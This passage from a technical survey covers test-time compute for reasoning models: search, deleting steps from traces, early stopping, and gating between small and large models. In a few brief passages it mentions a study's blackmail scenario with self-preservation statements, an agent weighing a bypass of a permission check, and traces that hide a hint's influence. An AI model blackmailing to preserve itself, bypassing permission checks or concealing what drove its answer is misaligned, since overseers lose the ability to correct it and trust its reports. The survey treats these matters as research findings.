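Guidance helps most when the generator is weak and the budget is small. Particle filtering beat best-of-64 by 13 points with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 4 with the strongest Qwen model. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, the weakest of the three generators also gained the most. But a weak generator is also most likely to fill the pool with hopeless prefixes, which is why guidance barely helped on Yu and colleagues' hardest problems, even with a single trace. Search works best on problems that the generator sometimes solves, with a scorer trained on similar problems.

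Best-of-N is the sensible default with a strong generator and a modest number of samples. It matched every search that Cinquin and colleagues tried while using fewer tokens. If software can check the answers, independent sampling becomes more attractive as the budget grows.

Another option is to let the generator reason for longer. With long reasoning switched off, Giannone and colleagues' corrected search raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 from 16.6% to 38.9%. The same model scored 35.5% with long reasoning and no search, and 41.1% with long reasoning and best-of-N. The long-reasoning runs allowed 32,000 tokens per trace instead of 12,000, but they needed no scoring during generation.

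All these search experiments used generators with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger generator writes more viable steps, which makes over-optimisation less likely but also leaves less for search to improve.

A builder can test for over-optimisation by running the search at several widths on problems with known answers, and recording both the score of the returned trace and whether its answer is right. If going from 16 to 64 candidates raises the average score from 0.90 to 0.96 while accuracy stays at 72%, the wider search is mostly selecting traces that the scorer overrates. Comparing the search with best-of-N at the same number of tokens shows whether it is worth keeping at any width. It also helps to count the distinct first steps among the surviving traces. If accuracy has stalled and nearly all of them share one first step,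 maximin selection or sampling survivors from a flatter distribution is worth trying before a larger budget.

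## Deleting steps from a single trace

The methods in this section take a single trace, usually a finished one, and remove steps the answer doesn't need, whereas search pruning chooses among several partial solutions. A PRM trained on correctness is little help in finding unneeded steps because those steps can still be correct. Most of the methods take their scores from the generator instead.

### A ten-step example

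The common procedure is to score every step and delete a chosen share of them, starting with the lowest-scoring. The generator then has to answer immediately from the remaining steps. If the answer is still right, the deleted steps count as redundant.

Suppose the problem asks how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The trace and scores below are invented.

| Step | Tokens | Importance |
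|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 30 | 0.05 |
| 2. Plans to count multiples of 3 and of 5 and add them | 40 | 0.70 |
| 3. Finds 33 multiples of 3 | 25 | 0.30 |
| 4. Finds 19 multiples of 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 5. Adds them to get 52 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 6. Notices that this counts multiples of 15 twice | 45 | 0.90 |
| 7. Finds 6 multiples of 15 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 8. Subtracts to get 52 − 6 = 46 | 20 | 0.40 |
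| 9. Lists the multiples of 15 as a check | 50 | 0.10 |
| 10. Repeats that the answer is 46 | 15 | 0.08 |

Deleting the lowest-scoring 40% of steps removes steps 1, 5, 9 and 10, which contain 110 of the 280 tokens. The rest is still a readable solution. Deleting 60% also removes steps 3 and 4, so the trace no longer shows where the 52 comes from. The generator will probably still answer 46, because step 8 states it. Deleting 80% leaves only steps 2 and 6, but a capable generator could redo the counting without writing it down.

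A right answer after deletion is weak evidence that the remaining steps are sufficient, because the generator may have copied the answer from a surviving step or worked it out again.

### Step entropy

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, score a step by how uncertain the generator was while writing it. This signal is a by-product of generation, because the generator already computes a probability for every possible next token. If $c_{i,j}$ is the text before token j of step i, the step's entropy is

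$$H(S_i) = -\sum_j \sum_w p(w \mid c_{i,j}) \log_2 p(w \mid c_{i,j}),$$

where w runs over the vocabulary. A token adds 1 bit if the generator is torn equally between two words, and 0.08 bits if it gives one of them 99%.

Once all the other steps are known, a step provably can't carry more information about the answer than its own entropy. But a step can be useful without adding information. The factors in "17 × 24 = 408" determine the result, so the step may have almost no entropy, yet a generator that has to answer without it must do the multiplication unaided.

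The bound also applies to a step's total entropy, but the researchers recommend dividing by the number of tokens to remove the bias caused by step length. A 100-token step averaging 0.1 bits per token totals 10 bits, while a 5-token step averaging 0.5 bits per token totals 2.5. Ranking steps by their average deletes the long step first, although its bound is four times as high.

To test the signal, Li and colleagues took traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 50 mathematics problems and masked some steps by replacing them with a placeholder. The generator then wrote only the final answer. Accuracy stayed at its original level with up to 80% of the lowest-entropy steps masked. It began to fall at 40% when they masked steps at random, and immediately when they masked the highest-entropy steps. Beyond 40%, masking high-entropy steps led to lower accuracy than giving the generator no reasoning.

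Fifty problems are too few to rule out a small loss, since the standard error is about 6 points. In larger runs, masking 80% of the steps lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 62.2% on a set of 40,000 problems and from 48.4% to 47.3% on another set of 90,000.

The saving is also smaller than 80%, because the masked steps contained only about 40% of the tokens. The surviving steps were about six times as long on average as the masked ones. On GSM8K, the same rule shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's traces by only 1.3%.

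Accuracy on easy benchmarks is weak evidence that the right steps were kept. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, solved 94.1% of GSM8K problems with its full traces and 93.9% with no reasoning text, so no choice of deletions could have lowered its accuracy much.

### Attention and the likelihood of the answer

A generator also produces attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. Steps that receive little attention when the generator writes its answer are candidates for deletion. *ThoughtFold* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) averages the attention from the answer tokens to each step in a middle layer of the network. *CRISP* (Lan, Dai and Li, 2026) sums the attention from the end-of-reasoning marker to each step across all layers.

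Lan and colleagues chose the marker because, in the deeper layers, the answer tokens attended mostly to it and little to the steps themselves. The marker seems to collect information from the reasoning and pass it to the answer. If so, attention measured directly from the answer may miss part of a step's influence. When they deleted the steps the marker attended to most, the final answer became much less predictable to the model. Deleting the steps it attended to least had a small effect.

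CRISP combines attention with the likelihood of the answer. It goes through the trace in order and considers keeping, deleting, rewriting or merging each step, with the attention score limiting the options. If C is the shortened trace so far, x the problem, y the answer and a(r) the edited step, CRISP chooses the edit with the highest

$$\log p(y \mid x, C, a(r)) - \log p(y \mid x, C) - \beta\,\text{length}(a(r)).$$

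With their setting of β = 0.005, a 40-token step must raise the answer's log-probability by 0.2 to be worth keeping, which multiplies the answer's probability by about 1.22. The generator supplies these probabilities without extra training, but it has to process the text again for each possible edit. The rule can also undervalue preparatory steps. In the ten-step trace, planning to count the multiples may not make the answer, 46, more likely until the counts appear.

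### Unlearning a step

Entropy and attention describe what the generator did at a step, which may differ from how much its answer depended on the step. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, measure the dependence by altering the generator. They have it answer from the prefix h before step n, then train a copy to make that step unlikely after h, with a penalty for changing its predictions elsewhere. The step's credit is

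$$c_n = \big|\,\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n \mid h) - \ell_{\text{altered}}(a_n \mid h)\,\big|,$$

where $a_n$ is the original generator's answer and ℓ its average log-probability per token. If the probability of a one-token answer drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the credit is 0.69.

Retraining the generator for every step would be far too slow in routine use. The researchers did so for 1,000 correct traces, labelled the top 40% of steps as important, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels from the text. A builder would use this model's score, which estimates a step's importance without retraining the generator.

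They compared the measured credit with attention and entropy by deleting steps from 50 correct traces. Using credit to choose the deletions generally preserved accuracy best, especially when most steps were deleted. Their test always hid the step that stated the final answer, so the generator couldn't copy it. The entropy procedure doesn't include this safeguard.

The altered copies answered unrelated questions about equally well whether they had unlearned a high-credit or a low-credit step, so general damage doesn't explain the difference in credit. But the credit is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether a step supports or undermines the answer. That answer is whatever the generator would have given at that point, whether or not it was correct.

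### From shorter traces to shorter answers

Deleting steps from a finished trace doesn't save computation, because the generator has already written every token and scoring the steps adds more work. The savings come later, from training a generator to write shorter traces.

ThoughtFold creates the examples for this training with a prune-and-verify search. Starting from a correct trace, it uses binary search to find a short prefix from which the generator still answers correctly. It then ranks the steps in that prefix by attention and searches for the smallest share it can keep without losing the correct answer. Shortened traces that succeed become preferred examples, and those that fail become negative examples that discourage cutting too much. The binary search assumes that a longer prefix never does worse, so it can miss an early stopping point when a trace reaches the right answer, moves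 away from it and later returns to it.

The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before and after training with four of these methods. CRISP has no AIME result.

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step entropy | 88.2% → 85.0% | 3,704 → 2,439 | 63.3% → 57.1% | 15,843 → 6,839 |
| CRISP | 87.4% → 84.2% | 3,053 → 1,146 | – | – |
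| ThoughtFold | 85.8% → 94.4% | 5,590 → 2,089 | 55.4% → 57.2% | 13,232 → 7,013 |
| Interventional credit | 90.8% → 91.9% | 3,713 → 948 | 51.5% → 56.3% | 10,485 → 4,356 |

The rows are hard to compare because the same untrained generator starts from different accuracies and lengths in each paper. Comparisons within a paper are more reliable. In ThoughtFold, ordinary reinforcement learning that didn't try to shorten traces raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.8% to 93.6%. Most of the apparent accuracy gain therefore isn't due to deleting steps, although the shorter traces are.

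Interventional credit also seems to help more with length than with accuracy. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it reduced traces from 6,557 tokens to 2,491 and raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.9%. A simple penalty on the length of the whole trace reached 73.7% with 4,233 tokens, and a method that used attention as its step signal reached 73.1% with 2,922. On graduate-level science questions, the credit-trained model halved the length of its traces and lost 1.3 points of accuracy.

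CRISP mostly rewrites steps rather than deleting them. It rewrote 57%, merged 18% and kept 3% unchanged. A second, larger model then rewrote the result as continuous text. Without this final rewrite, the trained 7-billion-parameter generator scored 70.6% on MATH-500 instead of 84.2% and produced longer traces.

Shorter training examples don't guarantee shorter output. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models to imitate compressed traces from larger ones. The smaller models' output shrank about as much as the training data when the original traces were short, but stayed wordier than the training data when the originals were long. A builder should therefore measure the saving in the trained model's output rather than estimate it from the training set.

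### Stopping early

Stopping a trace once further reasoning is no longer useful saves tokens immediately. This can only remove the end of the trace, but most of the waste may be there. In ThoughtFold's experiments with Qwen3-8B, traces averaged 9,932 tokens after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on cuts to the end alone reduced the average to 6,628, and adding the deletion of internal steps reduced it to 5,874. Cutting the end thus accounted for about four fifths of the saving.

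Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, treat the decision as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses between taking what it has and paying to continue. The reward for stopping after step i is

$$r_i = A_i - \lambda L_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the accuracy of an answer forced at that point, $L_i$ the number of tokens so far and λ the price of a token. At λ = 0.00005, another 1,000 tokens must raise accuracy by at least 5 percentage points to be worth writing.

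Many earlier methods stop once the current answer is likely enough to be right. Suppose two prefixes each lead to the right answer 60% of the time. Another 400 tokens would raise this to 90% for the first, and another 2,000 tokens would raise it to 65% for the second. With the per-token penalty above, continuing is worth 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 for the first and 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 for the second, while stopping is worth 0.60 for either. The system should therefore continue the first and stop the second, but a confidence threshold would stop both or continue both. Ehab and colleagues prove that the loss from using the best fixed threshold can be arbitrarily large, though their proof uses an artificial case and doesn't show how large the loss typically is.

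Training the stopping rule required generating traces for about 40,000 problems, forcing an answer after every step, and checking each answer. This took about four days on four A100 graphics processors for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The rule is a small learned addition to the generator, which stays unchanged. It takes the generator's internal state at the end of each paragraph and returns a probability of stopping. Training starts with a high penalty per token and lowers it gradually, because a rule trained with a low penalty from the start tends to learn never to stop.

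The table shows the changes in accuracy (in percentage points) and tokens. DRPO-7B is a version of the DeepSeek model that other researchers had already trained to be brief.

| Generator | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.7, −59% | +0.7, −61% | −0.9, −7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.7, −20% | −2.9, −35% | −1.5, −6% |
| DRPO-7B | −0.5, −19% | +0.1, −26% | −7.5, −54% |

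(The running text of the paper gives +2.7 and −53% for the first generator on MATH-500.)

The rule saved the most tokens on problems that the generator was overthinking. It saved few on AIME, except with DRPO-7B, where it halved the reasoning and accuracy fell from 44.4% to 36.9%. The researchers chose among their stopping rules using a score equal to the relative token savings minus seven times the relative loss of accuracy. By that formula, the DRPO-7B result scores about −0.64, worse than never stopping early, although the paper lists it as +0.17. On GPT-OSS-20B, a competing method that prompts a second model to judge whether the reasoning is sufficient did about as well on average.

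These savings also depend on the system forcing a bare answer by writing the opening of the answer box itself. When the researchers did not constrain the answer section, the two 7-billion-parameter models often resumed reasoning there after an early stop, while GPT-OSS-20B mostly just gave the answer. Anyone building such a system should therefore count tokens in both the reasoning and answer sections.

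### Repeated ideas and hard problems

Reasoning models repeat themselves, which makes single deletions look safer than they are. In the ten-step trace, steps 7 and 9 both show that there are six multiples of 15. Deleting either one changes nothing, so a test that removes one step at a time would score both near zero. Deleting both leaves step 8 subtracting a 6 that no remaining step explains. Checking the final answer won't reveal the gap, because step 8 still states 46.

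If the generator continues writing after a deletion, it may reintroduce the deleted idea. Macar and colleagues define an idea's *resilience* as the number of rounds of resampling needed before it stops reappearing. In their blackmail scenario, self-preservation statements lasted only about one to four rounds, while important planning statements were harder to remove.

An edited trace is also text that the generator might never have written. In the same scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences barely changed the outcome, while sentences the model had produced at that point could change it a great deal. A generator's response to a trace with many steps deleted may likewise be a poor guide to how it used the original.

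Deleting steps lowers accuracy most on hard problems. Masking 80% of low-entropy steps lowered the AIME 2024 scores of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek models by about 7 points each, which is only two problems, and QwQ-32B's score by about 5. Qwen3-8B seemed to improve, from 79.3% to 81.5%, but those percentages match 23 of 29 problems and 22 of 27, so the two runs were probably scored on different numbers of problems.

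On a hard problem, one of several repeated checks may find a real error, even though such checks are an obvious target for deletion. The geometry trace described earlier contained two nearly identical remarks about a possible mistake, and only the second mattered. None of the experiments here deleted just the checks from hard problems, so the idea that they matter there is plausible but untested. Lyu and colleagues targeted reflective remarks for deletion, which made up 30% of the steps in their long traces. Students trained on the shortened traces did no better than students trained on traces shortened without regard to such remarks.

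### Whether the choice of signal matters

The masking experiments suggest that it matters a great deal which steps a builder deletes. But Lyu and colleagues found that student models reached similar accuracy whether their training traces were shortened using entropy, the improbability of the words actually written, or a small model trained to judge which words a text can lose.

They attribute this to all three signals keeping the same essential steps, but their figures don't support that for every pair of signals. They measured overlap as the number of steps kept under both signals divided by the number kept under at least one. The last column shows the overlap expected if the steps for both signals were chosen at random.

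| Share deleted | Entropy and improbability | Entropy and trained model | Two random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Entropy and the trained model agreed about as often as they would by chance. It seems more likely that many steps in these traces are interchangeable, at least as training material.

The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments use the shortened trace differently. In a masking test, the generator has to answer from the damaged text. A student instead learns from thousands of damaged examples and writes its own complete trace at test time, so a gap in one example does little harm. ThoughtFold's results fit this explanation. When its search chose internal steps at random instead of by attention, the trained Qwen3-8B was 1.1 points less accurate and wrote about 640 more tokens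 per problem.

The signal did matter when Lyu and colleagues deleted individual words. Deleting by entropy or improbability removed about 30% of the numbers, operators and other mathematical symbols, while the trained model removed 15% and mostly cut common words. Protecting the symbols from deletion under entropy and improbability nearly closed the gap in accuracy. The effect of rewriting the traces also depended on the subject. Students did worse on mathematics the more the rewriting changed the structure of the argument, but even a complete reorganisation often did no harm on general knowledge and science questions.

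### What the reader loses

A shortened trace can make the reasoning look more certain than it was. Without steps 5 and 9 of the example, a reader doesn't see that the generator first got 52 or that it checked the number of overlaps. Much of the wording in a CRISP trace comes from the rewriting stages, so the trace is weak evidence of how the original generator reached its answer.

Importance scores also measure a step's effect on the answer, which may not be what the reader cares about. If an agent writes that it considered bypassing a permission check but doesn't bypass it, the remark may have no effect on the result and score near zero, even though someone overseeing the agent would want to read it.

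Some influences are spread across so many steps that no single step reveals them. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They selected 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added longer and longer portions of each trace to a prompt without the hint and sampled new endings. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. Deleting every step with a small effect would remove much of the evidence of the hint's influence.

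Developers who shorten finished traces can keep the originals for anyone who needs to inspect them. If they instead train the generator to be brief, only the short trace exists. When that trace contains no check, a reader can't tell whether the model skipped the check or did it without writing it down.

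## Gating: when to accept a step, retry it or call a stronger model

A gate acts while the trace is still being generated, so it can reduce the compute needed for generation, unlike deleting steps from a finished trace. A small model generates most of the steps, and the system draws extra samples or calls a larger model only where a score suggests that doing so would help.

### Rewriting low-scoring steps

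The simplest gate of this kind is *reward-guided speculative decoding* (RSD), from January 2025. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, have a small *draft model* write a step, which a PRM then scores. If the score $s_d$ reaches a threshold δ, the step joins the trace. Otherwise a large model writes its own version from the same prefix:

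$$y = \begin{cases} \text{draft step} & \text{if } s_d \ge \delta \\ \text{large model's step} & \text{if } s_d < \delta. \end{cases}$$

The usual setting is δ = 0.7. The system keeps the large model's version without scoring it.

In ordinary speculative decoding, the large model checks the draft token by token, and the output has exactly the distribution that the large model would have produced alone. RSD drops this guarantee, so it can accept a good step that the large model would have worded differently.

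RSD solved 88.0% of MATH-500 problems with a 7-billion-parameter draft model, a 72-billion-parameter large model and a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The large model alone solved 85.6% and used about 4.4 times as much arithmetic. Averaged over six benchmarks, RSD scored 72.7% and the large model alone scored 71.8%.

The gate also adapts to difficulty. In a smaller configuration, the draft model wrote every step for 84% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but only 19% of the hardest.

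A system can instead respond to a low score by sampling the step again from the same model. Liao, Xu and colleagues compared extra sampling from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RSD, which also calls a 7-billion-parameter model. The small model alone solved 73.8% of MATH-500 problems. Taking the best of 16 candidates at every step raised this to 76.0%, and beam search raised it to 78.2%, while RSD reached 82.6%. The comparison didn't equalise computation, but it suggests that more attempts are a poor substitute for a better model when the small one can't do the step.

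Retrying until a step passes also gives the scorer more chances to accept a wrong step. If the scorer accepts wrong steps 10% of the time and all five attempts at a step are wrong, at least one passes 41% of the time. A builder who allows retries should limit them to a few and then call the larger model.

### When a rewrite helps

RSD relies on the large model doing better wherever the draft scores badly, but this failed in one of the paper's own experiments. With general-purpose Qwen models on science and engineering questions, raising the threshold δ from 0.6 to 0.9 sent more steps to the large model and lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 59.3%. The large model alone scored 57.4%.

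*ARBITRAGE* (Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the draft of each rejected step with the large model's rewrite, scoring both with the same PRM. The rewrite scored higher only about 40% of the time, across a wide range of thresholds. When RSD sent 70% of steps to the large model, about 40% of all steps were therefore rewritten with no gain in PRM score.

They give two reasons. The first is that the PRM sometimes gives a low score to a draft that is essentially correct, and the large model writes much the same thing. In one geometry solution, it reproduced two rejected steps almost word for word. The second is that both models may make the same mistake on the hardest steps.

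Their ideal rule compares the two versions. If $s_t$ is the score of the large model's step, the system should call the large model only when

$$\Delta = s_t - s_d > \tau.$$

Δ, called the advantage of the large model, compares two models at the same prefix, whereas the advantage used earlier compares a step with the average of the generator that produced it.

The rules disagree about both of these invented steps, with δ = 0.7 and τ = 0.1.

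| Step | Draft's score | Large model's score | Δ | RSD | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up an unusual substitution | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 | rewrite | keep |
| Simplifies a long fraction | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | keep | rewrite |

Each rule pays for one call to the large model. RSD gains 0.02 from it and the ideal rule gains 0.20.

The ideal rule can't run in practice, because computing Δ requires the large model's step. Maheswaran and colleagues therefore trained a *router* to predict, from the prefix and the draft, whether the large model's step would score higher. They took 30,000 math problems, had both models write the next step from the same prefixes, and scored both versions. The label was 1 if the large model's step scored higher and 0 otherwise. With Llama models, 38% of the labels were 1, so they discarded some of the examples labeled 0 to balance the data. They started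 from a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and also gave the router, as input, which model had written each earlier step. During generation, one pass of the router replaces the PRM's score.

The router reduced latency by a factor of up to 1.62 on MATH-500 and 1.97 on OlympiadBench, compared with RSD at the same accuracy. The researchers processed one problem at a time with each model on its own GPU, so the savings might differ on a busy server.

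The router predicts how likely a rewrite is to raise a step's score, but not by how much. Suppose that rewriting one step has a 70% chance of raising its score by 0.02 and otherwise lowers it by 0.02, for an average gain of 0.008. Rewriting a second step has a 40% chance of raising its score by 0.5 and otherwise lowers it by 0.05, for an average gain of 0.17. Even a perfect router of this kind would give the first step priority, although rewriting the second gains more on average. In one test, the trained router correctly classified 70% of the steps where the draft was good enough and 73% of those where the large model did better, but the rank correlation between its output and the gain, Δ, was only 0.15.

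The labels also include the PRM's mistakes. If the PRM gives higher scores to the large model's style, the router will learn to call the large model for that style. A builder can check for this by completing traces from each model's version of a step and comparing how often they reach the right answer.

*Accelerating Large Language Model Reasoning via Speculative Search* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecSearch, which drafts candidate steps for a tree search with a small model and compares their PRM scores with a running estimate of the PRM's scores for the large model's own steps. A draft scoring 0.55 passes if the large model's recent steps scored about 0.5, but a draft scoring 0.75 fails if they scored about 0.9. This would decide both steps in the table correctly without a trained router, provided that recent steps resemble the current one. However, the large model mostly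 writes steps that the small model failed at, so the estimate may come from unusually hard steps and be too low. The researchers report speedups of up to 2.12 times with comparable accuracy on GSM8K and MATH.

### Retrying an agent's action

A bad action by a software agent can waste much more computation than a bad line of algebra from a mathematics model, because the agent may spend many further steps undoing it and rereads a growing history at each one. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues built a gate for this setting in *SWE-VERIFIER* (October 2026).

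A 4-billion-parameter model scores each action that the agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent executes the action. If not, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them all, and the agent executes the best one. The gate never calls a stronger agent.

The training data came from 500 successful runs by two strong coding agents. At each step, the researchers sampled five actions from weaker and stronger models, removed near-duplicates and executed the rest. GPT-5.6 then used the results to score the actions. The small model learned from about 30,000 labelled actions to predict both the results and the scores, without being given the results as input.

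The table shows how many real software issues the MiniMax-M2.7 agent resolved, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The ± figures give the spread between runs.

| Gate | Issues resolved | Cost | Steps with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00× | 0% |
| The agent checks every step itself | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35× | 100% |
| Untrained 4B model, every step | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26× | 100% |
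| Untrained 4B model, low scores only | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20× | 12.61% |
| Trained 4B model, score only | 76.93% ± 0.95 | 1.05× | 0.45% |
| Trained 4B model, criteria then score | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09× | 3.43% |

The best gate gained 1.73 points, not much more than the spread between runs. If the spreads are standard deviations over three runs, the standard error of this gain is about 0.95 points. The researchers also chose the thresholds for this agent on 202 of the 500 test issues. The result for a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is better evidence because they didn't tune the threshold on it. That agent's resolution rate rose from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost.

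The cost figures treat the small model as free, but it scores every action, including the 96.57% that trigger no alternatives, and the best version makes two calls per action. A builder who rents hardware for this model would pay more than 9% extra.

The score-only gate intervened about 106 times in a run of 500 issues, and the agent resolved about seven more issues than it did without a gate. For the gate to account for the whole gain, about one intervention in 15 would have to turn a failure into a success. That is possible, but random variation could easily explain part of the gain.

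Checking more steps didn't reliably help. On the 202 issues used for tuning, the score-only model worked best when it triggered alternatives at 0.47% of steps, with 72.28% of issues resolved. Comparing alternatives at every step lowered the rate to 67.16%, slightly below the 68.48% without a gate. The model seems better at detecting a bad action than at choosing between similar ones. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because its training groups contained clearly different actions, while a single agent's proposals often differ only in detail.

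The timing of a check also mattered in the researchers' earlier trials, though each setting had only one run. Comparing alternatives as the agent finished its work resolved 76.6% of issues while checking 4% of steps, and comparing them at every fifth step resolved 75.0% while checking 21%. When the researchers told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals, the rate fell to about 70%, and the agent moved from exploring the code to fixing it at different times than usual. Sampling alternatives without changing the agent's instructions is therefore safer.

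### Which judge to trust

The score can come from the draft model, the large model, a trained PRM or an independent general model. In *Vanguard* (November 2026), Mao, Fan and colleagues compared these options for agents that work from images, such as website screenshots.

In Vanguard, a 2-billion-parameter model proposes four candidate steps. A judge estimates the probability that each candidate is right, and the system keeps the best one if its probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise, an 8-billion-parameter model writes the step. The judge is Jev, a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability and writes no text. The table shows the share of correct steps on web and phone tasks, with thresholds that send a similar share of steps to the larger model.

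| Judge | Web (Mind2Web) | Phone (AndroidControl) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, draft model alone | 43.2% | 32.4% |
| No gate, large model alone | 63.8% | 48.8% |
| Draft model checks itself | 55.0% | 41.7% |
| Large model grades from 0 to 9 | 62.8% | 44.2% |
| Large model, yes or no | 65.3% | 44.0% |
| Separate 32B model, yes or no | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| Jev, yes or no | 66.6% | 51.0% |

The draft model was the worst judge of its own work. The two best judges had written neither version, but one of them is much larger than both the draft model and the large model, so independence may not be the reason. A trained 7-billion-parameter vision-language PRM reached only 61–63% on the web tasks, even though it sent more steps to the large model. On mathematics, Jev roughly matched trained PRMs.

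A judge also needs the same observations as the agent. Jev's web result fell to 63.1% without the screenshot and to 60.8%, below the large model alone, with a screenshot from another task. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a judge that is given the proposed command but not the latest test results.

Accuracy improved more than speed. Mao and colleagues show that a gate saves time only if

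$$c_K + c_D < \alpha\, c_p,$$

where $c_K$ is the time to draft the candidates, $c_D$ the time to judge them, $c_p$ the time for the large model to write a step, and α the share of steps accepted. On a household-robot task, these times were 0.97, 0.47 and 2.09 seconds, so the gate had to accept at least 69% of steps to break even. It accepted about 72%, and the measured speedup on a subset of the steps was only 1.06 times. The saving is larger when the large model is slower.

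Most of these tests scored one step at a time after a correct history. On 116 full tasks in real Android apps, the gated system succeeded on 29.3% and the large model alone on 28.0%, which is no clear difference. The large model generated only 29% of the steps in the gated system.

### Adding an exact check

Sometimes a system can also run a slow but reliable check, such as a program's hidden tests or a proof checker. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, May 2026) works out when a quickly computed score justifies running the slow check. The paper studies complete answers rather than steps, but the same trade-off arises wherever a step can be checked exactly.

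Let $c_{\text{rew}}$ be the cost of generating and scoring one candidate, $c_{\text{ver}}$ the cost of checking it, and h(R) the probability that a candidate with score R passes. If these are known, the cheapest way to find a correct answer is to check a candidate whenever h(R) exceeds the threshold τ* that solves

$$c_{\text{ver}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{h(R)-\tau^*,\,0\}\big] = \tau^* c_{\text{rew}}.$$

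The expected total cost is then $c_{\text{ver}}/\tau^*$.

Suppose that a fifth of candidates get a high score and pass the check half the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. Generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. Checking is then worthwhile only for candidates with more than a 1/3 chance of passing, so the system should check only the high-scoring ones. It would use an expected 30 units to find a candidate that passes, compared with about 79 if it checked every candidate. If a check takes 0.1 units instead, the threshold falls to about 0.013 and the system should check everything. The right threshold depends on the compute needed for generating and checking, as well as on the quality of the scores.

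In practice nobody knows h for a new problem. The researchers' algorithm, ADAP, generates candidates in growing batches and checks the highest-ranked ones until one passes. It requires only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, so the scores don't have to be calibrated. Under that assumption, the expected work of generating and checking candidates is provably at most 154 times the optimum, a bound too loose for planning a budget. In experiments, ADAP needed 2.9 times less work on competition mathematics and 5.5 times less on programming than the most efficient fixed numbers of candidates and checks that solved every problem. Both comparisons left out problems for which the generator had produced no correct answer.

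### Setting a threshold

The threshold for having the large model rewrite a step should depend on how much the rewrite costs and how much it helps. If calling the large model costs 0.1 cents and a right answer is worth 2 cents, a rewrite is worth it if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points.

A builder can measure the gain on problems with known answers by having both models write the next step from the same prefixes, then letting the normal system finish each trace. The figures below are invented.

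| Draft's score | Share of steps | Right answers, draft kept | Right answers, step rewritten | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 10% | 12% | 15% | 3 points |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 20% | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 25% | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Above 0.8 | 45% | 92% | 93% | 1 point |

Rewriting is worthwhile for steps that score in the two middle bands. A single cut-off at 0.8 would also trigger rewrites of the lowest-scoring steps, where usually neither the original nor the rewrite succeeds. The mistake in those cases may be in an earlier step, so returning to an earlier prefix or starting again may be a better use of the budget.

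These measurements need a fair amount of data. With 1,000 steps in a band and one continuation from each version, the standard error of the gain is about 2 points when success rates are near one half. Gains from individual steps don't add up over a trace, because a later step may repair an earlier one. The builder should therefore test the chosen rule on separate problems and compare its accuracy and total cost with those of each model alone.

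If the judge is calibrated and the system accepts only steps with at least a probability τ of being correct, at most a share 1 − τ of the accepted steps should be wrong. Mao and colleagues note that calibration must hold for the *selected* candidates, because the highest of four scores is more likely to be an overestimate. On selected web actions, Jev's expected calibration error was 0.11, versus 0.28 for the large model answering the same question.

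### Recognising a threshold that has drifted

A threshold that worked in testing can become wrong when the problems, the models or the format of the steps change. Even a small shift in the scores can matter. In Zou and colleagues' tests with the untrained model, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the share of steps with alternatives from about 5.5% to 13%. Lowering every score by 0.1 and keeping the threshold at 0.2 would have the same effect.

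The share of steps that the gate rejects is the easiest warning sign to monitor. With a threshold of 0.5, this share was stable for Vanguard, which sent 23% of steps to the large model on development data, 26% on new tasks and 23% on unseen websites. But a change in the share doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong, since a good gate should reject more steps when the problems get harder.

The share of steps sent to the large model can also stay the same when the threshold is no longer right. If the operator replaces the large model with a better one, the draft's scores don't change, but rewriting becomes more worthwhile. A router trained on the old pair of models will keep predicting the gains from the old large model.

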